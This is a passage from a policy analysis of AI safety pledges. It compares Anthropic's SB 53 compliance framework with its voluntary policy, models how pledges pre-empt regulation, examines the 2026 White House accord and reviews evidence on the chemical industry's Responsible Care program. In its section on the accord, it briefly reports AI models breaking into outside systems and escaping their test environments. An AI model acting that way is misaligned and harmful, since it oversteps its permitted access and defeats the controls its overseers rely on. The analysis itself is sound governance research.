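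### Does legal force make promises shallower?

If companies promise less when a promise is enforceable, a framework written for SB 53 should commit a company to less than a voluntary one does. Anthropic is the best test so far because it has one of each. In December 2025, its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the promise to pause, and Anthropic could have submitted that policy as the framework SB 53 requires. Instead, on December 19, thirteen days before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

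The new document covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, safeguards and incident response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Midas Project objects that the document commits Anthropic to little. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic put its detailed commitments where the law couldn't enforce them and gave the state a vague document that would be hard to violate. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it.

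Anthropic gives a different account. It says it supported SB 53 because it thinks developers should be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it praised the law for leaving them flexibility in how they do so. It said its compliance framework built on practices it had followed for years, and that its voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, including where that differs from the law or goes beyond it.

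A company that wants to experiment with ambitious rules may have good reason to keep them out of a document that can get it fined. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy several times between February and July 2026, and such experiments are easier when lawyers don't have to approve every sentence. If the law had made the fuller policy binding, Anthropic might have published only a thinner one.

But this defense supports most of the prediction, because it implies that the company will make its deeper promises only where nobody can enforce them. OpenAI's experience may have confirmed to other companies that this is prudent. Its more detailed framework exposed it to an accusation of breaking the law within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, and it has since written a separate document for European law.

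The size of the fine can't explain Anthropic's caution, since $1 million is trivial to it. Gallagher argues both that the penalty is too small to deter companies and that the law led Anthropic to minimize its commitments. These claims can both be true if companies fear something other than the fine. If a company that sells itself on safety were found to have broken a safety law, the finding would embarrass it, worry its business customers and help anyone else suing it.

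Anthropic's next policy change counts against a simple version of the prediction. On February 24, 2026, less than ten weeks after publishing the compliance framework, the company dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. Legal liability for breaking the policy can't have been the main reason, because Anthropic had kept the policy outside the part of SB 53 that enforces frameworks. Its stated reasons were competition, ambiguous tests and the slowness of governments. Even if the promise had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have deleted it and published a justification within 30 days, and it did publish a justification for changing the voluntary policy.

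The law also limits what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to both documents. If Anthropic had secretly ignored its promise to pause while advertising it, California could have sued. The two documents therefore differ more in whether Anthropic has a legal duty to follow them than in whether it may lie about them.

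The evidence moderately supports the prediction. Anthropic promised less where it had a duty to comply, but its voluntary promise also became shallower, for other reasons. One company and two documents aren't enough to tell how deep the compliance framework would have been under a law with no penalties.

The result seems at odds with Downs's environmental treaties, where stronger enforcement went with greater depth. The difference is probably in what each party gains from enforcement. A state that accepts penalties in a treaty also gains the right to see other states punished, so it can promise more. A company that writes its own framework gains no such right, and it can most easily avoid penalties by writing a weaker text. If an outside body wrote one standard for every developer, each would benefit from its rivals' compliance, and enforcement might support deeper promises as it does in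 treaties. Europe's code is a partial example. Independent experts drafted it for the whole industry, and it is more demanding than California's law and backed by larger fines, but each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The main argument against fixed standards is that they would soon be out of date. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. In Ball's view, the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, so engineers should lead. Anthropic's history partly supports him. Its models outgrew its quick tests of biological knowledge within about three years, and a legislature that had written those tests into law in 2023 might still have been debating their replacements. Even xAI's very precise limit on lying turned out to be lenient and open to dispute.

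Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think it follows that the companies should. In American accounting, a private body of experts, rather than the companies themselves, writes the standards that auditors apply, and a federal regulator supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Such bodies might be slow, or depend too much on the industry for expertise, but they could update a standard without the pressure of launching a product of their own.

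Ball's argument also supports flexibility in what a framework contains more than in when a company may weaken it. A law could let engineers set the thresholds and tests but still make the framework harder to revise by requiring a notice period, except for changes that an independent reviewer agrees make no one less safe.

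## Do companies pledge in order to avoid regulation?

A state that refuses a treaty can usually carry on as before, because no legislature above it can impose the same duty, but an AI company that refuses to make a pledge may be regulated by law instead. This makes depth harder to measure, since depth depends on what a party would have done without its commitment. If the alternative to a pledge is a strict law, the pledge can burden a company considerably and still leave it freer than the law would have.

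### Just enough restraint

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how polluters can use voluntary restraint to avoid regulation. Firms first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers who want less pollution then decide whether to organize, which takes time and money. If they do, the two sides lobby against each other, and the result determines how strict the law is. Because the firms move first, they can cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to organize.

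A simplified version with invented numbers replaces the lobbying contest with a fixed chance of success. Suppose campaigners want a law requiring *y* = 10 weeks of safety testing before each release of an AI model. Each week is worth *v* = $20 million to them, a campaign costs *K* = $60 million, and it succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5. If companies already promise *x* weeks, a law would add only the remaining *y* − *x*. The campaign is then no longer worth its cost when

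*pv*(*y* − *x*) ≤ *K*

The smallest pledge that prevents the campaign is therefore

*x* = *y* − *K*/(*pv*)

which comes to four weeks.

| Chance of success | Cost of the campaign | Smallest pledge that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $60 million | None needed |
| 50 percent | $60 million | 4 weeks |
| 75 percent | $60 million | 6 weeks |
| 50 percent | $40 million | 6 weeks |

Companies therefore make deeper pledges when the threat is stronger, whether because campaigning is cheaper or because it is more likely to succeed. In the first row, nobody would campaign even without a pledge, so the companies have no reason to make one.

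The pledge is also weaker than the law it displaces, as long as campaigning costs something. It may still be worth having. The pledge's four weeks of testing are worth $80 million to the campaigners. A campaign would bring them an average of five weeks, worth $100 million, but only $40 million after they paid for the campaign. The companies gain too. If each week of delay costs them $100 million, the pledge costs them $400 million, while a campaign would cost them an average of $500 million, plus any spending on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off in this way. In this example, though, people who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it are worse off, because they get four weeks of testing instead of an average of five.

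The pledge's depth also depends on the baseline. It is four weeks when measured against what the companies were doing when they made the pledge, which is one of the baselines Downs and colleagues suggested for treaties, but minus one week when measured against what would have happened without it. A researcher who compared the companies' conduct before and after the pledge would see a real improvement but overlook the law that would have passed without the pledge.

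Maxwell and colleagues also tested the first consequence using American data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups in each state as a sign of how easily its residents could organize, and found that releases fell faster where membership was higher. This fits the model, but states with many conservationists may also have more demanding customers or stricter inspectors, so the threat of new laws may not explain the whole difference.

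The model assumes that a pledge lasts, which is doubtful for AI companies. If the chance of a law falls from 50 to 25 percent after the companies have made their promise, the pledge they need falls from four weeks to nothing, and a company that can easily revise its promise has a reason to do so. A law would stay in force until somebody repealed it. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause may be an example, since the company partly blamed slow governments, though it complained that its rivals faced no rules, which is different from no longer fearing a law. On either explanation, pledges become weaker as regulation becomes less likely, which is when the public has fewer other protections.

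### How many companies have to sign?

If a pledge prevents a law, it protects every company in the industry, including those that never signed. Each company would therefore prefer that the others make and keep the pledge. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2008) model a regulator that sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens a tax if the industry misses it. They found that free-riding need not ruin such an agreement, because some firms may meet the target on their own.

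Suppose ten companies face a law that would cost each of them $250 million, and the government will hold off if the industry as a whole spends $1.2 billion on safety. Five companies can cover this by spending $240 million each, which is less than the law would cost them. If one left, the remaining four would have to pay $300 million each, so they would accept the law instead. Each of the five therefore stays, because the law would take effect if it left. The other five companies pay nothing, so they do better than the five that pay, which still save $10 million each by avoiding the law.

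This weakens treaty theory's assumption that everyone who matters has to sign. It may also explain why a large AI company would keep a pledge that its rivals ignore. But the reasoning works for pollution because one factory can make up for another by cutting more than its share, and many AI risks can't be offset that way. If five companies test their models thoroughly and a sixth lets a dangerous one escape, extra testing by the five doesn't undo the damage. A core of careful companies could satisfy a government that looks at the industry's total effort, but a single disaster at a company outside that core could still lead to a law that covers them all.

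A pledge by a core group of companies may also do less to weaken support for regulation than a pledge by the whole industry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested experimentally how descriptions of voluntary environmental programs changed support for government rules among voters, activists and government officials, the people who would have to demand or write a law. Fairly modest programs reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

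The experiments support what seems to be the most doubtful part of the pre-emption model, that people will settle for a promise weaker than the law they want. Surprisingly, such promises worked even on activists and officials, who should be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. But survey answers may not predict how a legislature votes, and these questions were about the environment. People who have just read about AI agents breaking into companies may be harder to reassure.

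### The White House accord

The threat of regulation had grown by September 2026, with congressional elections five weeks away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good.

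On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Some reports call it by the title on the document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The signatories were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
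- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

The idea for Trump's AI industry pledge seems to have come from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg then drafted the text and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

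The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." It then sets out four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
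2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls are working as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same thing.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord says only that companies "should" establish the layers, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It ends more firmly, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this." Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text but describes the layers as mandatory. Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump instead called it "morally binding," as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers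 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord requires little change from the companies that were already most careful. Anthropic already had some outside review, and OpenAI had a board committee that could halt a release. The accord probably requires more change from Nvidia and xAI. For all six companies, it contains less than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because it sets no danger thresholds and has no provision for holding back a model.

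The auditors' job is also narrow, because they assess whether a company's controls work "as intended," and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore approve a weak control that works as designed. The second layer depends heavily on how much authority the internal team gets. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

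The accord looks much like the pledge that Maxwell and colleagues describe. It came when public anger was high, its terms were modest, and it was reportedly written by a company that could have faced regulation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as settling the matter, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, and Trump still opposed such legislation.

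Trump's opposition is also a problem for the theory. If he would probably veto a strict law, the chance of getting one was low, and the companies had less reason to pledge in order to weaken demand for it. They may have been thinking about a future president, or about state legislatures and courts, which Trump doesn't control. Trump also had reasons to want a pledge. He could offer it to voters worried about AI without imposing new rules on an industry that he wanted to grow and whose executives supported him. The Straits Times notes that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The economists' model includes only companies and the people who want a law, so it leaves out a politician who, like Trump, shares the companies' interest in avoiding a law and signs the pledge with them.

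### What has happened since

The accord set no dates, and for two months it produced little that outsiders could check. The administration set up a task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC.

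On December 3, the task force met all six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
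| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord sets dates, such as January 1 for having an auditor, which make it easier to check than most AI pledges. But it sets no date for the auditor to finish, and the companies commit only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All five steps are also about setting up a process, so a company could complete them on time without changing how it trains or releases any model.

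The companies accepted these dates a month after the elections, when a pledge made only to get through the campaign should have been fading. That counts a little against the most cynical reading. The threat of regulation hadn't faded either, however, because Congress was considering tougher proposals than before. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by December 4:

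- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

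Each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They therefore go well beyond the accord, which leaves every release decision to the company.

It is hard to say how likely any of them is to pass. At the time of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. But the accord hasn't ended the demand for regulation. California and several advocacy groups sued AI companies in November, and members of Congress kept writing bills. If the companies hoped a modest pledge would satisfy everyone who wanted a law, either they promised too little or too few of them signed.

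### Pledges as a step toward law

Companies often describe their pledges as a step toward regulation. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start," and Zuckerberg used the same words. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the earlier White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national system. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

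Regulation has followed pledges before. After the White House commitments of 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, though Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 made much of the Seoul text legally binding. A pledge can make such laws easier to write by giving officials a tested draft, and it can make it awkward for the companies that signed to call the idea unworkable.

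But a company trying to avoid strict regulation might also ask for a law. Suppose the companies in the earlier example promise four weeks of testing and then ask Congress to require four weeks of everyone. The law would require nothing new of them, it would bind rivals that had promised less, and it might persuade legislators to stop asking for ten weeks. A company's support for a law that matches its existing pledge is therefore much weaker evidence about its motives than support for a stricter law would be.

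By this test, most of the companies' records are mixed. In 2024, a few months after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down and undergo yearly outside audits. Much of this resembled what the companies had just pledged, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The argument has merit, since fifty sets of state rules would be burdensome, but it also suits a company that wants to avoid regulation, because Congress is unlikely to act.

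OpenAI's position on federal rules has also changed. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favored an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous." In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request closely matches what the pre-emption model predicts, because OpenAI was asking for a voluntary commitment to count in place of a legal one. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI moved partway back by proposing government intervention and shared limits on development.

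Meta's record fits the pre-emption model best. It refused to sign the European code in July 2025, and fourteen months later its chief executive reportedly drafted an American pledge with no penalties.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to be using pledges as a step toward law. It said in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brockman, by contrast, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. He gave his own money, so his donations aren't OpenAI's policy, but he did sign the accord on its behalf. Donations like these are better evidence of motive than speeches, because they cost money and change the odds that a law will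 pass.

Even Anthropic's support for regulation has limits. The company backed SB 1047 only after legislators had weakened the bill, partly at its request, and SB 53 largely required what the company was already doing. Musk fully endorsed SB 1047, the stricter of the two bills, but xAI has a poor record on its own pledges. A company can sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still neglect its voluntary commitments before one passes.

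Secrecy could also stop a pledge from becoming a law. Under an executive order of June 2026, the administration developed a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before their wider release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had met the leading companies to discuss how it would regulate such models, but was keeping the rules private. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than two dozen other organizations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the rules. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that Congress needs to see the framework to write safeguards into law, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules in their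 favor.

The three federal proposals are a better test of the companies' intentions than anything they have faced, because each would give the government a power over releases that no company has offered in a pledge. A company that opposes all three may have honest objections to how they are written. But it could show that it wants more than its own pledge by proposing a version it would accept, in which an outside body can block a release.

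## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

AI safety pledges are only a few years old, and nobody has the data to measure what they have changed. American chemical companies have made similar promises since 1989, and researchers have tracked pollution and accidents at thousands of their plants. This record is the best available test of whether the depth critique applies to firms as well as states.

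### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox cite polls in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* showing that the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

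The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a program called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to accept it. The program's six codes contain more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, explosions, workers' health and dealings with neighbors.

The codes told companies what to organize but set no emission levels. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it either by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. AI safety frameworks that let each company set its own thresholds leave similar freedom.

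Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. One director described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The directors were executives of the member companies, and antitrust law limited the penalties they could impose on competitors.

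King and Lenox used the program to test two views that closely match the two schools of treaty theory. The first is that companies would adopt the codes on paper but not carry them out, because nobody would punish them. The second is that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new values and shared expertise could change companies' behavior without formal penalties.

### Did members pollute less?

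Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

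Members of the program tended to be larger and better known than other firms. They also emitted more than similar firms did and worked in more polluting parts of the industry.

After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. This result is statistically significant in the ordinary model but not in a model with fixed effects, which removes lasting differences between firms. The fixed-effects estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the program had slowed members' improvement, but they were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

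They also examined total emissions, using the years before 1990 as a baseline:

| Model | Change in non-members' yearly rate of improvement after 1990 | Change in members' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, ordinary model | +10.8 percentage points | +1.7 |
| Firms, fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants, ordinary model | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 |

On this measure, the gap between members and non-members is significant in all four models. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the program, which fits the results for firms. The results for plants are more favorable to the program, because members' plants did start improving faster, though their pace increased less than that of other plants.

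Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The comparison with non-members shows that most or all of the members' improvement would probably have happened without Responsible Care. Someone who looked only at members' emissions before and after 1989 could have credited the program with a large improvement.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the earlier study couldn't settle the question. Dirty firms may have joined because they found it especially hard to cut pollution, in which case a simple comparison would make the program look worse than it was. Some of the production data was also very poor. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

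Their solution was to look at a company's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join the program, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Differences in the pressure companies face at their other plants can therefore help separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

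A working paper covering 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the program didn't reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants produced 7 to 9 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting this figure by 6 percent a year, so joining the program would have offset more than a year of reductions.

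The version they published in 2013 covers 1,759 firms and 3,278 plants, and its results are worse for the program. Members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants and had 15.1 percent higher pollution intensity. The effect's size depends on the sample and the method, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

The working paper is also relevant to Dawson and Segerson's idea that a core of firms may keep an agreement going while others free-ride. It found a small group of plants that polluted less because of the program, but a much larger group that polluted more.

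### Why accidents fell

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the program did reduce accidents. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital, and estimated that membership made an accident 69.3 percent less likely, cutting the yearly rate from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants. For accidents involving chemical leaks, fires and explosions, or breaches of safety rules related to the codes, the reduction was about 86 percent.

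These figures need some caution because the reduction appears only in comparison with a model's estimate. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, but the model estimates that members would have had 4.31 outside the program. That estimate is nearly four times the rate at plants that were outside it.

That estimate relies on a different law, which forced companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that emitted a lot of these were more likely to join Responsible Care, since they had to reduce their pollution anyway. The economists argue that the law has no direct effect on safety, because a filter that captures fumes doesn't prevent explosions. This is plausible, although a company that rebuilds part of a plant to capture fumes may also fix other things.

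The main result is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually use. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which would be a drop of a bit under a third. The program probably did prevent accidents, but the 69.3 percent figure may be much too high.

The economists suggest that the same companies kept the safety codes but not the pollution code because they had more to gain from preventing accidents. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and it often wrecks the company's own equipment. Many of the reported pollutants were unregulated, so releasing them cost the company little. Preventing accidents was also cheaper, because it depended largely on managers' attention, while cutting pollution required new equipment.

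This explanation is an inference from comparing two studies, neither of which tested it. It does fit the sums involved. On the more cautious estimate, preventing accidents saved the 1,037 members' plants about $180 million a year in property damage alone, or roughly $174,000 each. But accident prevention was both cheaper and more profitable, so the evidence can't separate the two effects. Among AI companies, a cheap safeguard that protects only strangers would probably spread if cost is the main obstacle, but not if companies care mainly about harm to themselves.

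Companies lose a lot from accidents, yet they needed a program to prevent them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think this was because managers were not paying enough attention. Under the program, chief executives had to sign a yearly safety report, their peers pressed them at quarterly meetings, and plants had to audit themselves. These measures are close to the managerial school's remedies, and they seem to have worked where a company's interests already favored keeping the promise. Similar measures might help with AI pledges that companies have merely neglected, such as the pledge to offer rewards for bug reports.

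If the explanation is right, outside certification should do little to prevent accidents, because companies already want to prevent them. The association made certification mandatory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, and found no statistically significant average effect. The explanation predicts this result, but it could also mean that the certifiers were lax, or that serious accidents are too rare to reveal a modest effect.

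The program had no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents, which is harder to explain because they should be among the most expensive accidents for a company. The data included only about 100 fatal accidents, though, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

### Membership as cover

States tend to join treaties that ask for what they were going to do anyway, but Responsible Care attracted many poor performers.

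In von Stein's study of the IMF treaty, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and on breaking the rules was −0.53. In the chemical accident study, the corresponding correlation was positive, at 0.29 for all accidents and 0.52 for those most closely related to the codes. For unmeasured reasons, the firms most likely to join were also the most likely to have accidents.

King and Lenox suggest that poor performers used the program as a "smoke screen." If every member displays the same logo and follows the same codes, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. A member can also respond to a lawsuit by showing that it followed accepted practice.

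A hypothetical example shows why this attracts the wrong firms. Suppose lawsuits, inspections and campaigns cost a clean company $2 million a year and a dirty one $10 million. Membership costs $1 million and reduces these losses by 30 percent. The dirty company joins because it saves $3 million, while the clean one stays out because it would save only $600,000, less than the membership fee.

Now suppose an auditor checks that members pollute little. Membership is more convincing, so it reduces these losses by 60 percent. The clean company saves $1.2 million and joins. The dirty company could save $6 million, but it has to clean up first. If cleaning up costs $4 million a year, it will do so and join. If it costs $6 million, the company will stay out. In both cases, the public can now infer from membership that a company pollutes little.

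Some evidence suggests that the program did protect its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident harmed other chemical firms more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm fell once the program existed. King and Lenox compare the companies with fishermen. A fishing village that overfishes runs out of fish, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when people think badly of it. A trade association can therefore serve its members by improving their image without reducing their pollution.

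The evidence that firms joined to shield themselves from scrutiny is weaker. Dirty firms had the most to learn from cleaner ones, which could also explain why they joined. Firms that were members in 1990 had mostly joined the trade association before it adopted Responsible Care, so their pollution is weak evidence of why they accepted the program. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than non-members, though King and Lenox saw no sign of dirty firms rushing to join.

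The contrast with treaties is also only partial. The accident study relies on companies having been more likely to join if another law already required them to cut their pollution, which is just what the depth critique predicts. A promise that nobody checks is easy to make, both for a company that already does what it promises and for one that never intends to.

AI pledges seem to attract both kinds. The first companies to sign the White House commitments in 2023 probably had little to change, while the September 2026 accord includes both Anthropic and xAI. A customer or judge who knows only that a company signed the accord can't tell whether its safety practices are closer to Anthropic's or xAI's.

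### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry has a much better reputation for regulating itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, examine and grade each plant. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's own insurer considers those grades when setting premiums.

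In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. The institute had fewer members, and they competed less with one another because the government regulated electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could also act on what the institute found. Twice, the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

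Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The institute was backed by the threat of closure, much as Scholz's lenient inspector was backed by the threat of prosecution. Its members knew that it could involve the commission, though it rarely had to.

But the case for the institute is less rigorous than the case against Responsible Care. Every company that ran an American nuclear plant belonged to the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and may deserve much of the credit.

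Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company sets up procedures to monitor and reduce its effect on the environment, and an outside certifier rather than a regulator checks them. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't set emission levels. Still, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that certified American plants had cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Their data covered more than 3,000 plants, and they accounted for each plant's earlier pollution and legal record.

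Customers may have made the certificate worth having. Ford and General Motors, for example, told their suppliers to get certified, so a supplier that lost its certificate could lose business.

Outside audits appear to have reduced pollution under ISO 14001 but had no measurable benefit for accidents under Responsible Care. One possible explanation is that auditors matter most where a company has little reason of its own to make an effort. This is tentative, because the two studies cover different programs and different kinds of harm.

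| Scheme | Who checks | What a company risks by failing | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | No cut in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Its certificate | No measurable further effect on accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Outside certifiers | Its certificate, and perhaps customers | Larger cuts in pollution |
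| Nuclear institute | Inspectors from the industry | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Probably safer plants |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders." These outsiders have to know enough to detect violations and be independent enough to punish the members responsible. Trade associations usually lack the independence, and journalists and campaigners often lack the knowledge.

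### The proposed AI standards body

Leading AI companies have been planning a body of this kind. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). It would decide which models count as "frontier" and test them for dangers, working with government laboratories where national security was involved.

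Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release according to Kahn, though others report up to 30 days. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

The second stage would address two weaknesses of Responsible Care. Companies would no longer assess themselves, and those that refused to take part could lose access to the American market. This stage would also cover foreign companies and others that had never made a pledge, if they wanted American customers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

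Many in the industry welcomed the proposal, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and David Sacks, who usually opposes regulating technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version in which the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Lawfare.

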